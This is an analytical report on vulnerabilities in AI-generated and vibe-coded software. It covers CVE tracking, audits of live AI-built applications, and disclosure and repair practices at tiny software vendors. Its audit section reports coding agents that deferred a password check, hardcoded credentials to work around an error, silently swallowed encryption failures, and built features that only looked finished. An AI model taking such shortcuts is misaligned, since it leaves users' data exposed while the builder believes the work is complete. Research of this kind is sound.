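Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Code in the Wild*, tried to identify AI-written code from the code itself. They combined existing detectors of AI text and applied them to the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub and to more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs. They measure AI's net effect as its share of the flaws introduced minus its share of the fixes. This score is above zero for every language in the breakdown, from 0.4 points for Rust to 7.6 for C#, so AI introduces a larger share of flaws than it repairs. But in the study's account of the trend over time, AI's share of fixes exceeds its share of new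 flaws for most of the period. The study also describes the same positive scores as good news in one sentence and bad news in another. The definition and the breakdown by language agree, so they are the better guide to what the study measured.

The detector is too inaccurate to support either reading. It correctly classified 72% of test files, half of them human-written and half AI-written, and its error rates imply that it labels about 29% of human files as AI-written. In the real projects it labelled 25% of Java files and 27% of C files as AI-written, which is no more than would be expected if none of them were. Differences of a few percentage points between introduced and repaired flaws are well within the detector's error.

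*Vibe Security Radar*, a public tracker from Georgia Tech's SSLab security lab, relies on explicit evidence instead. It collects published advisories, looks for the commit that fixed each flaw, and uses the project's history to find the earlier commit that introduced the faulty lines. It then checks that earlier commit for the signature of an AI tool, such as a co-author line or a bot's email address. A language model examines the flaw and assesses whether the AI-signed commit caused it. Vibe Security Radar lists closed-source code and tools that leave no signature among the things it cannot detect, so the booking system would never appear in it.

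The tracker had confirmed 74 cases by the time the lab publicised its results in spring 2026. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* reports about 18 in the last seven months of 2025 and 56 in the first three months of 2026, and rates 14 of the 74 as critical and 25 as high-risk. The site later showed 78 for the period up to 24 March 2026. Cases rose from six in January to 35 in March. This probably reflects greater use of agents and more attention to a few projects, because a sixfold rise in two months is far too fast to come from a change in the quality of AI code.

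OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant whose developers are known to rely heavily on vibe coding, has more than 300 advisories. The developers removed most traces of AI tools, so the lab could confirm only around 20 cases, which is still more than a quarter of the total. Hanqing Zhao, the tracker's founder, told Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* that the true number across open source is probably five to ten times what the lab detects, or roughly 400 to 700.

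The lab scanned 46,831 advisories and found a fix for 24% of them, so it could trace about 11,200 flaws. If the estimated 400 to 700 cases are among these, AI caused 4% to 6% of them. By Zhao's figure, Claude Code alone made more than 4% of public commits on GitHub in one month of early 2026. If AI had written 4% of the relevant code, and its code were as flawed as human code, we would expect about 450 cases, which is within the estimate.

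Other figures for AI's share of code are much higher. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* says AI writes roughly half of all committed code in organisations that have adopted the tools. At that share, AI code as flawed as human code would have caused about 5,600 of the traceable cases, at least eight times the lab's estimate. That would suggest either that AI code is much safer than human code or that the lab misses far more cases than it thinks.

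AI-linked CVEs should be compared with AI's share of the code at the time the flaws were introduced, which nobody has measured. Today's share is the wrong comparison because many flaws that reach the CVE list are in code that is years old, from before agents wrote much of anything. The estimate of 400 to 700 is therefore plausible, but it rests largely on one project and cannot show whether AI code is more or less flawed than human code. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Zhao said that the count is a lower bound and not a ratio. The number of AI-linked CVEs will keep rising for some years even if AI code is no worse, because there is more of it to find flaws in.

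### Code that somebody reviews and code that nobody does

When a competent person works on the code, the results for AI-assisted and human-written code are similar. In *SWE-chat*, commits made by a human and an agent together add about as many findings, net of fixes, as human commits do, and in the March comparison the high-risk alerts are equal. Both samples cover developers on public projects, so the results apply best to people like the booking firm's programmer. Her login code is probably about as safe as if she had typed it herself. The evidence doesn't support the halved density in the invented table in this report's first section. With d left at 1.0, that table would show 320 exploited flaws a year instead of 160.

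The evidence on unreviewed code is less direct, but it suggests that such code has more vulnerabilities than human-written code. Vibe-coded commits in *SWE-chat* had nearly four times the findings of human ones, and raw model output did worse than human code in Python and Java. At four times the density, the table's total would be 1,280. That is an upper guess, given the doubts about the *SWE-chat* gap, but the calendar page could be worse than those commits, because the people in *SWE-chat* were developers and the partner who made the page is not. No study has compared code by people who cannot program with a human baseline. The right baseline is unclear, because the partner could not have written the page without AI. The clinics would otherwise have rented a product from a larger company, and none of these studies scanned commercial products of that kind.

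Zhao advises reviewing AI output as one would a junior developer's work, especially code that handles logins or user input. That is easier with ten changes a day than with a hundred. At the company that He and colleagues studied, human review declined as output grew, so a firm can gradually stop reading its code, and take on more risk, without ever deciding to.

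## What audits of complete AI-built applications have found

Most of the comparisons so far looked at functions and commits, which are too small to show a missing access check like the one in the booking firm's calendar page. Deng and colleagues examined 200 complete applications live on the internet, in what is probably the most detailed audit of this kind so far.

The paper has two published versions, and their numbers differ. The first version classified a program as vibe-coded if AI had written more than 85% of its commits and lines, and the current one requires 90%. Results that hold in both versions deserve more trust than results that changed.

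### From 74,800 projects to 200

AI coding tools leave traces in the projects they work on. Claude Code, for example, keeps a settings folder under its own name, and pages made with Lovable carry a hidden tag naming Lovable as the author. Deng and colleagues searched GitHub for such traces and found 74,800 candidate projects. They removed a few enormous projects and those that looked too slight to be real programs, such as ones with under 500 lines, fewer than ten commits or almost no documentation. That left 38,078, and testing for AI authorship cut the number to 9,041.

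The test for AI authorship is the least reliable step. Some commits name an AI tool as co-author. For the rest, the researchers treated emoji, tidy bullet lists and unusually full descriptions in the commit message as signs of AI. The collection could therefore include work by people who write tidy messages themselves, and miss work by developers who remove the AI's signature and rewrite its messages. *Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?* (2026) avoids this guesswork by accepting only projects whose creators call them vibe-coded, but that yielded just 335.

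About 94% of the programs in the first version were web applications, and the median project took under ten days from first commit to last. About 11% of the 9,041 had a working public address. The 200 audited programs are a random sample of the live web applications.

### Four AI audits and two human reviewers

Two AI agents, one running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the other GPT-5.3-Codex, audited every application twice, each time with a different set of security instructions. The first version of the paper shows how the resulting pile of reports shrank:

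| Stage | Reports left |
|---|---|
| Four AI audits of each application | 9,353 |
| A model merged duplicates and dropped reports that nobody could act on | 1,934 |
| Another agent traced whether an attacker could reach the flaw, and tried a harmless probe on the live site | 1,513 |
| Two of the researchers each had to judge the flaw exploitable | 1,471 |

In the current version the total is 1,186.

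The two human reviewers rejected 42 of the 1,513 reports that reached them, or under 3%. Perhaps the checking agent had already removed nearly all the false alarms. But the reviewers read the AI's report alongside the code, and it is harder to reject a confident explanation than to find no flaw when reading the code alone. The total could also be too low, because it leaves out any flaws that all four audits missed. One of the auditing models came from the same family as the tool that wrote many of the programs, and a model that omits a security check when writing code may also miss its absence when auditing.

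### What the reviewers confirmed

The 200 applications averaged about six vulnerabilities each, and 91% had at least one. The reviewers rated 65.77% of the vulnerabilities critical or high. In the first version, 90% of applications had a vulnerability, but 76.7% of the vulnerabilities were rated critical or high. The share of flawed applications is therefore fairly reliable, while the severity figure depends more on the reviewers' judgement and on which applications they sampled.

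The most common type is *broken access control*, in which a program lets a user see or do something that only someone else should be able to. The calendar page has this flaw. So does a program that hides the link to its administrator page from ordinary users but opens the page for anyone who types the address.

*Injection* flaws, which include SQL injection and cross-site scripting, come next. If a stranger types part of a database query into a clinic's surname search, a flawed program may return every patient instead of one.

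The third type is *authentication failure*, in which the program misidentifies someone. Its login may accept any password, or a password-reset link may still work a year later.

In the first version, the second most common type was cryptographic failures, which include exposed passwords and keys as well as weak encryption. The order below first place probably means little, because one mistake can fit several types. For example, a database password left in public code is a problem of cryptography, configuration and authentication.

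Deng and colleagues list exposed secrets among the patterns that set vibe-coded programs apart. But in the matched comparison by Mao and colleagues, the human code had more hardcoded passwords and keys than the AI code. However, developers who label their AI code are probably careful and know not to publish a password.

### Why small programs look worse

Vulnerability density fell as programs got larger, from 0.85 per thousand lines in the smallest to 0.22 in the largest. The first version, which used different size bands, shows the same pattern. Larger programs still had more flaws in total, with about two per program in the smallest band and 13 in the largest.

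This doesn't show that AI does a worse job on small programs, because human-written code can follow the same pattern. *Compared to What?* (2026) studies infrastructure code, the files that tell a cloud provider which servers and databases to set up. Human-written files that set up one item had 4.51 scanner findings per item, while those with twenty or more had 1.10. Among files of equal size, the AI-written ones had 4.9 times as many findings per item as the human-written ones at the smallest size and 1.4 times as many at the largest, where the difference could be chance. A comparison that ignored size would have mixed the effect of file size with the effect of AI authorship.

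The number of lines is also a poor measure of how much a program does. da Mota (2026), in *Comparing the Quality of Code Generated by Vibe Coding Tools*, gave three building platforms the same request for a wildlife-spotting application, three times each. Lovable's versions averaged about 5,700 lines, v0's 9,200 and Replit's 16,100, and about 60% of Replit's lines were duplicates. A scanner flagged 6 places for human security review in Lovable's three programs and 30 in Replit's, which is five times as many per application but less than twice as many per thousand lines. Duplicate code can therefore lower a platform's vulnerability density, which is another reason to compare flaws per application, the formula's L × d.

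### How the flaws got in

Deng and colleagues also investigated the cause of each flaw. Two of them read the faulty code, its comments and the commits that produced it, and described the cause in their own words. They then merged the descriptions into eight failure modes in three classes. *Memory defects* arise when the agent loses track of a security task. *Objective defects* arise when it puts a working feature ahead of a safe one. *Knowledge defects* arise when neither the agent nor the user recognises what security requires. The shares in the table are from the first version.

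| Class | Failure mode | Share of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Incomplete change propagation: a protection covers only part of the program | 12.6% |
| Memory | Forgotten obligations: a task marked "later" never gets done | 6.9% |
| Objective | Demo-oriented design: the program only has to look finished | 16.1% |
| Objective | Function-fix side effects: a repair switches off a protection | 14.5% |
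| Knowledge | Hidden security rules: the code breaks a rule that nobody stated | 43.9% |
| Knowledge | Hallucination: the code relies on something that doesn't exist | 0.6% |
| Knowledge | Insecure instructions: the user asks for something unsafe | 0.7% |
| Knowledge | User-dependent security: the agent leaves a step to a user who doesn't know about it | 4.6% |

In one application, an AI agent wrote the sign-in page before the database had a field for passwords. The code looks up the user by email address, but where it should check the password, the agent left a comment saying to add the check once the field existed and to log people in for now. The program went live without the check, so anyone who knows a customer's email address can log in as that customer with any password. The builder would not notice the flaw by testing with the right email and password, because that login works as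 expected.

In the second example, a video-processing program had 11 functions that anyone on the internet could call, including one that extracts frames and one that transcribes speech. An agent later added new functions and a check that rejects callers without a valid key, but it applied the check only to web addresses beginning with "/api/v1", where the new functions are. The 11 older functions have other addresses, so anyone can still call them. If the owner tests the new functions, they correctly refuse strangers, and the program seems safer.

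This flaw is hard to catch even for someone who reads every change, as the booking firm's programmer does. The change she would see correctly improves security, but the problem is in the 11 functions it doesn't touch, and she would have to remember that they exist.

The other classes include some more unusual cases. In one program, the agent ran into an error in the login service and worked around it by writing a single accepted email address and password into the code. Another program called an encryption function that doesn't exist. The call failed every time, but the surrounding code suppressed the error and the program kept storing secrets unencrypted. In a third, the agent followed written instructions to hide a paid service's access key with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet.

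The counts are better supported than the explanations for them. A commit doesn't show whether an agent lost track of the older functions or never looked for them. Human programmers also leave "fix this later" comments in live code. Deng and colleagues accept this, but argue that reviews and release checks usually catch such lapses in ordinary development and that vibe coders often have neither. That is plausible, but they did not measure how many of these lapses survive in human-built programs.

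### Replaying the moment a flaw appeared

To test whether the flaws were one-off accidents, Deng and colleagues restored each program's code to its state just before the flaw appeared, asked an agent for the same feature again, and checked by hand whether the same flaw, or a similar one, came back.

The baseline was Claude Code with a middle-sized model and a request phrased as a non-expert might. Seven other set-ups each changed one thing, either the model, the agent's instructions or the wording of the request. Replaying 70 vulnerabilities three times in each of the eight set-ups took 1,680 runs, or 210 per set-up. The first version covered only 15 vulnerabilities, in 360 runs.

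| Set-up | Flaw returned, current version | Flaw returned, first version |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 25.7% | 40% |
| Request asks for production-ready code | 11.0% | 13% |
| Security instructions added to the agent | 11.9% | 22% |
| Detailed technical request | 45.7% | 56% |

Asking for production-ready code more than halved the rate in both versions, although the request doesn't mention security. The difference between 11.0% and 11.9% is two runs out of 210, too small to show which addition is better.

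The detailed technical request did worst both times. Deng and colleagues think an agent with a precise specification follows it literally and uses less of its own judgement. If so, a programmer who specifies everything except security could get less secure code than a partner who knows nothing about programming, though she might catch the flaws when she reads it.

The strongest model did no better than the middle one. The first version had found a small gain, from 40% to 33%, which combined two large opposite changes. Claude Opus 4.7 reintroduced far fewer knowledge defects than the baseline (13% of runs against 60%) but more objective defects (67% against 40%). Each of these percentages is based on only 15 runs from a single program, so they are weak but plausible evidence. A better model has learned more of the unstated rules, but it may be just as likely to take shortcuts to get the feature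 working. Later models such as Claude Opus 5.5 may behave differently.

One flaw in the first version came back in 17 of 24 runs. When finishing a sign-in through another company's service, the agent stored the resulting access token, a key that lets the program act for the user, unencrypted in the database. Opus did this every time. In 32% of all runs in which a flaw returned, the agent had shown awareness of the risk, often by leaving a warning in a comment, which doesn't help a vibe coder who never reads the comments.

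The 25.7% measures how often the agent repeated a flaw that had already occurred once, not how often agents write insecure code. The researchers checked only for that flaw, so a run that avoided it may have created a different one. The agent avoided the original flaw in about three out of four baseline runs, which suggests that luck partly determines which flaws a builder ends up with.

### Adding a security paragraph

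*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) tests how asking for security affects whole applications. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each built 100 specified applications twice, once with and once without an extra paragraph of security requirements in an otherwise identical request. Scanners found about 20 problems per application without the paragraph and 13 or 14 with it, a fall of 35% after adjusting for the type of application. Most of the problems that disappeared were minor, such as missing protective settings that a browser reads. Serious findings in code the agents wrote themselves fell from 103 to 54.

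The paragraph also roughly doubled the number of outside packages each program declared, from about three to more than six. The agents treated the list of protections as features to build. Among comparable programs whose descriptions didn't mention users, 95% of those with the paragraph included a login or session package, compared with 45% of those without it. Known high-severity flaws in outside packages rose from 198 to 344. All the flaws from newly added packages came from three packages, and the 12 programs that used equivalents to those three had no such flaws. Naming safe packages in the request might therefore prevent most of the increase, although 12 programs is a small sample.

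Nobody confirmed that an attacker could exploit any of these findings. Andročec had tested for this in a smaller pilot, *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (2026), in which Claude Opus 4.8 built six applications twice each, once with the security section and once without it. Scanners and manual attacks confirmed 75 flaws, 51 in the applications built without the section and 24 in those built with it. All 13 flaws that he rated critical or high were in the applications built without it, and he found the most severe one only by manual testing.

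The pilot also summarises BaxBench, a 2025 test in which models write the server side of complete applications and only working programs count. Real attacks succeeded against about half of each model's working programs. BaxBench has no human baseline either, but it does count the working programs that resist attack, which Veracode's test does not.

### Tests and scans by security companies

Security companies, which have an interest in finding problems, have run similar audits. Tenzai had five coding agents build the same three applications from requests that did not mention security. According to the programme of AppSec Day Israel (2026), people verified all 70 vulnerabilities found in the 15 programs, though SecurityWeek had reported 69. The average is nearly five per program, close to the six that Deng and colleagues found in live ones. DryRun Security had three agents build two applications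 each and scanned every pull request. DryRun's chief executive said in Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* that agents often left out security components or made errors in the login logic.

Other companies scan live sites from outside, without the source code, and get very different numbers. Escape's *Methodology* describes an autumn 2025 scan of 5,600 applications, most of them made with Lovable, that found over 2,000 vulnerabilities and more than 400 exposed secrets. That is about 0.4 vulnerabilities per application, roughly a sixteenth of the rate in the audit by Deng and colleagues. Escape kept its scan passive to avoid damaging anything, left out health and education sites, and calls its results a lower bound.

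Symbiotic Security's *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (2026) includes low-severity flaws in its 98% figure. That figure represents 1,046 sites, the same number that lacked one low-severity setting, which tells browsers which device features a page may use. Symbiotic found a critical flaw on only 16% of the sites, and on 39 sites, or under 4%, a stranger could read whole tables of data.

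Even the 16% may be too high. It comes almost entirely from 172 sites where the database accepted a stranger's request to delete or change records. Symbiotic says it altered no data and only checked whether the system responded. Such a database can return "success" even when its access rules hide every record, so that the request would change nothing. That would explain why four times as many sites seemed to allow deleting as allowed reading.

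The security firm Red Access searched for exposed applications rather than flaws. It told Axios that it had found 380,000 public assets made with tools from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify, and that about 5,000 of them held sensitive corporate data. The Hacker News (2026) gives a lower figure from the same research, with just over 2,000 holding sensitive data out of about 5,000 that looked corporate. The platforms objected that a public page is not a security flaw, since some owners want their applications to be public. Lovable and Base44 also said that Red Access had not given them the addresses they needed to check its findings. Axios verified several of the exposures itself, including internal financial information from a Brazilian bank.

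### From these programs to tiny vendors

The audit by Deng and colleagues is good evidence that serious flaws are common in live vibe-coded applications. It is much weaker evidence for the second premise, which compares AI-written code with the code it replaces, because the researchers audited no human-built programs. In the first version, they used figures from OWASP, a non-profit that ranks web security risks, to represent human work. Broken access control affected 75.5% of the vibe-coded programs and 3.74% of the applications in OWASP's data. But the researchers put each program through four AI audits and a manual check, and OWASP's data was not collected that way. A fair comparison would put 200 human-built live applications of similar size through the same process. Many of those would presumably have at least one flaw too.

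All the audited programs are open source, while firms that sell software usually keep their code private. This changes which flaws appear. In one case, an agent saved copies of a program's database as files, expecting the owner to keep them out of the published code. The owner published the files, which contained users' email addresses and scrambled passwords. A firm with a private repository could make the same mistake without exposing the data to strangers.

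The collection also started from traces of only two tools, Claude Code and Lovable, although many of the projects used others too. Programs from a firm that uses a different agent could have different weaknesses.

Program size is a poor guide to vendor size. A bank's innovation team may write an application of 4,000 lines, and two partners may maintain 100,000 lines. The collection may also mix vendors, contractors and hobbyists, so the higher density in small programs does not show that small vendors do worse.

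### Ten thousand flawed applications a day

Deng and colleagues cite a figure from Lovable of more than 100,000 new applications a day. It is tempting to combine this with their own results:

100,000 × 11% live × 91% flawed ≈ 10,000 new flawed applications online every day

Each number has a source, but they describe different groups of programs. Lovable counts every project started on its platform. The 11% applies to projects that had reached GitHub and passed filters for length, documentation and AI authorship. Nearly half of the original candidates failed the first set of filters, and most Lovable projects probably never reach GitHub. If only a fifth of new Lovable projects resemble those in the collection and the rest never go live, the estimate falls to 2,000 a day.

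It could also be too low. Deng and colleagues counted a program as live if its repository contained a working link, but Lovable hosts the applications it generates, so a project can be online without a link on GitHub. If 30% were live instead of 11%, the result would be about 27,000 a day.

The 91% figure looks the most reliable of the three, since sampling error alone would put it between about 86% and 94%. But it describes programs with a median length of thousands of lines, most of which have server-side code that can contain flaws. A restaurant's menu page with no login or database gives an attacker little to exploit.

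As a rough check, Red Access found 380,000 applications in total across four companies' tools, a number Lovable alone would reach in about 35 days at 11,000 new live applications a day. Perhaps Red Access found only a small part of what was there, or most applications go offline within weeks, or far fewer than 11% ever go live. A sound estimate would need a random sample of published Lovable projects, which only Lovable could draw.

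## How very small vendors find, fix and report vulnerabilities

Most of the live applications in the audits had flaws, and the harm from those flaws depends partly on how many their makers later fix. In the formula, s is the share of vulnerabilities that stays unfixed. The third premise is that small makers leave a larger share unfixed than large companies do.

A flaw goes away only if somebody finds it, the vendor hears about it, someone repairs the code, and the repaired version reaches customers. If each of these four steps succeeds 84% of the time, half of all flaws remain, the share the invented table assumed for the new vendors. A small improvement at each step, to about 91%, would leave only 31% unfixed, and at that level the table showed no rise in exploited flaws.

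The flaw that the receptionist found in the booking firm's calendar page has to go through all four.

### Finding the flaw

A large vendor usually has security engineers, scanners that run on every change, and outside testers who occasionally attack the product. The booking firm has one person who can read code, and she didn't write the calendar page.

The closest research to the firm's situation is *Do You Speak Cyber?*, for which Weir, Dyson and Prince interviewed 20 senior people at companies making health software and devices. Small companies in this field can rarely afford a security specialist, so ordinary developers do the security work. One product manager worried about security but thought "we're not big enough that we have a big target on our back".

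The interviews also went against the researchers' expectations. Sixteen of the 20 interviewees described some kind of threat assessment, in which a team works out what could go wrong and how serious it would be. All seven who supplied Britain's National Health Service (NHS) did one, compared with nine of the other 13. A demanding customer may influence whether a firm assesses threats more than its size does. But the study counts firms with under 500 staff as small, and six interviewees worked for larger organisations, so it offers little evidence about a firm of two.

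Developers at small firms also tend to ask their social network for advice, while those at larger companies ask in-house specialists, according to a finding cited in *A Developer-Centric Study Exploring Mobile Application Security Practices and Challenges* (2024). A friend who programs may know that access checks matter, but is unlikely to read the calendar page's code and notice that they are missing.

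Some of this gap takes little effort to close. Weir, Becker and colleagues ran security workshops at three software organisations and interviewed staff before, immediately after and a year later. Teams with little or no security experience improved, and the improvement lasted. However, the sample is small, and the better practice staff described in interviews may not mean fewer flaws in their software.

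The best figures by firm size come from DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), a British government survey of 2,112 businesses.

| Share of UK businesses | Micro (under 10 staff) | Medium (50–249) | Large (250 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a formal security policy | 31% | 75% | 89% |
| Trained staff in the past year | 14% | 54% | 84% |
| Have a formal incident response plan | 21% | 57% | 76% |
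| Review the risks from immediate suppliers | 12% | 30% | 48% |
| Use an outside security provider | 44% | 70% | 42% |
| Have heard of the government's Software Security Code of Practice | 21% | 29% | 51% |

The sample covers cafés, builders and law firms as well as software makers, and most of the questions are about how a business protects its own computers, not the products it sells. A two-person software firm presumably knows more about computers than a two-person café, but its procedures are probably no more formal, because two people working together see little need for a written plan until something goes wrong.

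Micro businesses were also less likely than large ones to report a breach or attack (42% against 69%). Large companies probably attract more attacks, but DSIT can count only the breaches that businesses notice, and a firm with no one watching its systems will notice fewer.

### A report from outside

Outsiders find many flaws that vendors miss. Large companies often publish an address for security reports, sometimes in a security.txt file at a standard place on their website. The booking firm has a general inbox and a phone number.

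Even at large companies, public channels for reporting vulnerabilities are fairly new. *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities* (Neef, Schlunke and Hennig, 2025) found that half of the 40 companies in Germany's main share index had one in 2023 and over 90% had one in 2025. About a fifth of the companies asked answered the researchers' questions. They named legal obligations as a reason for setting up a channel and complained about staff shortages and the uneven quality of reports.

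No count exists of how many tiny software vendors offer a way to report vulnerabilities, so the nearest evidence is about makers of internet-connected devices. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) found that 199 of 491 manufacturers (41%) had a way to report vulnerabilities. The figure was 24% among the 68 manufacturers new to that year's list and 43% among the rest. The foreword says smaller vendors and newcomers are lagging, but the counts don't separate manufacturers by size, and one that is new to the list may be an old company with a new best-seller.

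The share of companies without a security contact also depends heavily on which companies are sampled. Consumer Reports' *More Smart Home Companies Want to Hear from Security Researchers* (2025) found that only 10 of 75 smart-home makers lacked a dedicated contact. Those 75 are probably better-known brands, and some had added a contact after the magazine began investigating a year earlier.

A published contact is only useful if somebody acts on the reports. *The Tragedy of Convenience* (2026) gives a rare count of what happens after a flaw is reported. The researchers found 177 services that exposed personal data through links sent in text messages, some with the same flaw as the calendar page. At one vehicle-transport company, adding one to the order number in the web address opened the next customer's quote.

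Only two of the 177 services had a page for reporting bugs, and the researchers found no usable contact at all for 27. They sent 150 reports, with instructions for reproducing the flaw and usually a video. Eighteen companies replied, and seven, or 4% of the 177, fixed the flaw. One provider said it received so many scam bug reports that it had mistaken this one for a scam. At the booking firm, the partner who reads the inbox is probably the one who cannot program, so he would have no way to tell a real report from a scam.

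Firm size does not explain this result. *The Tragedy of Convenience* doesn't split the services by size, and some of those that fixed their flaws were large. The researchers estimate that the fixes protected at least 120 million users. They also phoned a major American sporting goods retailer and spent about 15 minutes explaining the flaw to a representative and then a manager, who promised to follow up, but nobody did.

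### Triage and repair

If the receptionist phones the firm and the partner who answers believes her, the next step is triage, which means deciding how serious the flaw is and what to fix first. A large vendor has staff who rank each report and give it an owner and a deadline. In interviews by Weir and colleagues, seven of the 20 participants used scores for triage. A managing director described dividing a problem's importance by the work needed to fix it.

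Two partners can handle one flaw without a scoring system, but fixing it takes the programmer's time. She may be on holiday or have promised a clinic a new feature by Friday. She also has to understand a page that neither partner really wrote. An AI agent can probably add the missing check in minutes, but the page's export button may still give access to the same data without the check. In the audit by Deng and colleagues, about one flaw in eight came from a protection that covered only part of the program.

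Panesar and colleagues describe the accepted practice as replying to the reporter within a day or two and fixing the vulnerability within about 30 to 90 days. Only 28% of the device makers they checked had both a reporting policy and some published indication of timing. There don't seem to be any published repair times by size of software vendor, so the most direct test of the third premise isn't available. Some tiny firms might be the fastest to respond and others might never respond, and an average could hide both.

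### Delivery and notice

The booking firm runs one copy of its system, so the repaired page reaches all forty clinics at once. A contractor who installed a separate program at each of forty clinics has to repair each one and know which version each clinic is running. If the clinics install updates themselves, some will be slow. Only 34% of the businesses in the DSIT survey had a policy of applying security updates within 14 days.

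The clinics also need to know that strangers could have read their patients' details. A large vendor usually has a page of security notices, a mailing list and someone who writes the message. The two partners have to write forty emails admitting the mistake, and they might prefer to fix the page and keep quiet. Unless the system recorded who opened which appointment, they also can't tell the clinics whether anyone changed the number before the receptionist did.

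### Flaws that never get a CVE

Public warnings about vulnerabilities mostly depend on CVE numbers, and the software that tiny vendors make seldom gets one.

An older rule, still on the website of NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, excluded flaws from CVE listing if they were confined to one website or to a hosted service wholly under the vendor's control. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, objected that this left cloud customers without the information that normally comes with a CVE, such as workarounds, affected versions and patches.

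The current rules of the CVE Program, in force since August 2026, forbid refusing a CVE number to a flaw solely because the affected product runs in the cloud. They still advise against assigning numbers to flaws in products that were never publicly available. Flaws in a reminder program made for one clinic will therefore normally stay out of the CVE catalogue, however serious they are.

The booking system qualifies for a CVE number, but someone has to request it. The CVE Program recommends public disclosure when a flaw could cause significant harm, or when people other than the vendor need to act or assess their risk. Once the partners fix their only copy of the software, the clinics have nothing to install, so the partners could easily persuade themselves that neither condition applies. If a researcher had found the flaw, they could request the number without the partners.

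To assign its own vulnerability numbers, a supplier must have a public contact and a public page of security notices that needs no login, and must publish each record within 72 hours of disclosing the number. The rules also recommend at least two people or addresses for administrative contact, and two people could be the booking firm's entire staff.

Missing CVE numbers distort comparisons between vendors. A scanner that checks a clinic's software against the CVE catalogue will find nothing wrong with the reminder program. A clinic manager choosing between a large vendor with 200 CVEs and the booking firm with none might pick the booking firm as safer, although the large vendor may have more CVEs only because people look for its flaws and it publishes them.

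A CVE for a hosted service is less useful than one for software that customers install, because customers can't patch the service themselves. It can still prompt a customer such as a clinic to change passwords, warn patients or question the vendor about the flaw.

### Security costs per customer

Much security work costs the same however many customers a product has. Suppose a thorough outside review costs $30,000. A vendor with 20,000 customers would pay $1.50 per customer, while the booking firm, with its forty clinics, would pay $750 per clinic. If each clinic pays $100 a month, the firm takes in $48,000 a year, and the review would use up more than 60% of that.

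A small program should cost less to review. If the price falls in proportion to the code, reviewing a program a fifth as long costs $6,000, or $150 per clinic, which is still a hundred times the large vendor's cost per customer.

The partners may be making a sensible business decision when they skip the review. If it lowers the chance of a breach that year by five percentage points, and a breach would cost each clinic $5,000, the review is worth $250 to each clinic. It then pays for itself only if the firm serves at least 120 clinics. The $5,000 is a high estimate, since among the businesses that DSIT surveyed, the most disruptive breach of the year cost £4,000 or less in about 95% of cases, and the median was zero. These figures cover only costs to the business and leave out the harm to patients whose reasons for visiting became public.

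Cheap automated review would lower the fixed cost of security work. For now, interviews with small software makers suggest that this cost is hard to justify for a single small client. For *No Silver Bullet*, Asadi, Biering and colleagues (2025) interviewed people at 15 Danish firms, about half of which had fewer than ten staff. Large clients asked these firms for certificates, test reports and answers to questionnaires of 75 to 300 questions, while small clients asked for little or nothing. When one small client wanted a certificate, the supplier told it to pay for the work, because doing it for that client alone was not "a sustainable business". A freelance consultant called penetration tests, in which a hired expert attacks the system, "very, very expensive", and pointed out that a new vulnerability can make the result obsolete an hour later.

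A vendor that sells to small customers therefore pays more per customer for security and faces less pressure to buy it. The DSIT figures also suggest that small customers apply little pressure, since only 12% of micro businesses review the risks from their immediate suppliers. Across all sizes, 38% of businesses buy software from established companies and for that reason do not treat security as a major concern. That is a reasonable shortcut, but it does not protect a clinic that buys from a two-partner vendor in its second year of trading.

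A single demanding customer can change this for everybody. If a hospital insists on a review before it signs, the forty clinics benefit for free. This may partly explain why the NHS suppliers did so well in the health-software interviews.

### Upkeep and abandonment

The costs recur every year, because even an unchanged program needs updates to its third-party code and fixes for newly found flaws. A vendor can stop doing this work. Panesar and colleagues removed 35 manufacturers from their list in 2025, about 8% of the previous year's total, because the makers had left the market or their product websites had disappeared. Qardio, which made heart and blood-pressure monitors, closed too late to be removed. It apparently stopped shipping in the second half of 2024, but according to customers' posts its website was still taking orders in August 2025. Researchers had found vulnerabilities in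 its phone apps and its blood-pressure monitor.

Nobody keeps a similar list of tiny software vendors, but they may well close at a higher rate, because one partner taking a job elsewhere may be enough to end the business. The effect on security depends on where the software runs. When the booking firm shuts down its server, the calendar page's flaw disappears, although the clinics then urgently need another booking service. A contractor's programs keep running on the clinics' own machines after the contractor has gone, along with any flaws they contain.

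An organisation that builds its own tool has to absorb all of the maintenance, a fixed cost that subscription vendors spread over thousands of customers, according to The Next Web's *Is the ‘SaaSpocalypse’ a myth?* (2026). The team that went back to a paid issue tracker had learned this from its home-made one, which was built by an employee who led the testing team and was not a developer.

An engineer at the software company incident.io described how upkeep grew on an expenses tool they had built as a side project. The finance team asked for changes to the reports and then for an approvals step, and then bugs began to appear. Somebody built those features because colleagues asked for them, but hardly anyone asks for a security update, and it is the easiest part of upkeep to skip.

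Other teams are content with their replacements. SaaStr, a media business for software founders, replaced a paid portal for its sponsors with its own and has no plans to return to the vendor. By then it had spent nine months building and running its own applications. People write publicly about triumphs and regrets but seldom about ordinary results, so a handful of such stories doesn't show how many replacements last.

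Going back to a subscription is fairly good for security because the home-made tool goes out of use. The bad outcome is that staff keep relying on a tool after its builder has lost interest or left the company. Companies don't announce these cases, and nobody has counted them.

### Large vendors also leave flaws open

Size doesn't guarantee good practice at any of these steps. *The Coverage Gap* (2026) looked for a security.txt file at the 915 organisations that Chile has designated as critical operators and found one at 16. None of the country's four major banks had one. These organisations have security budgets, though the count would miss any that list a contact elsewhere on their sites. The flaw in Lovable's own programming interface left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days. A quarter of large British businesses have no formal incident response plan.

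In some ways the booking firm is in a better position than the sporting goods retailer. The receptionist's call reaches one of the product's two owners, and the other can fix it without asking permission. The retailer's caller reached a manager who apparently didn't understand the problem, and somebody else would have had to fix it.

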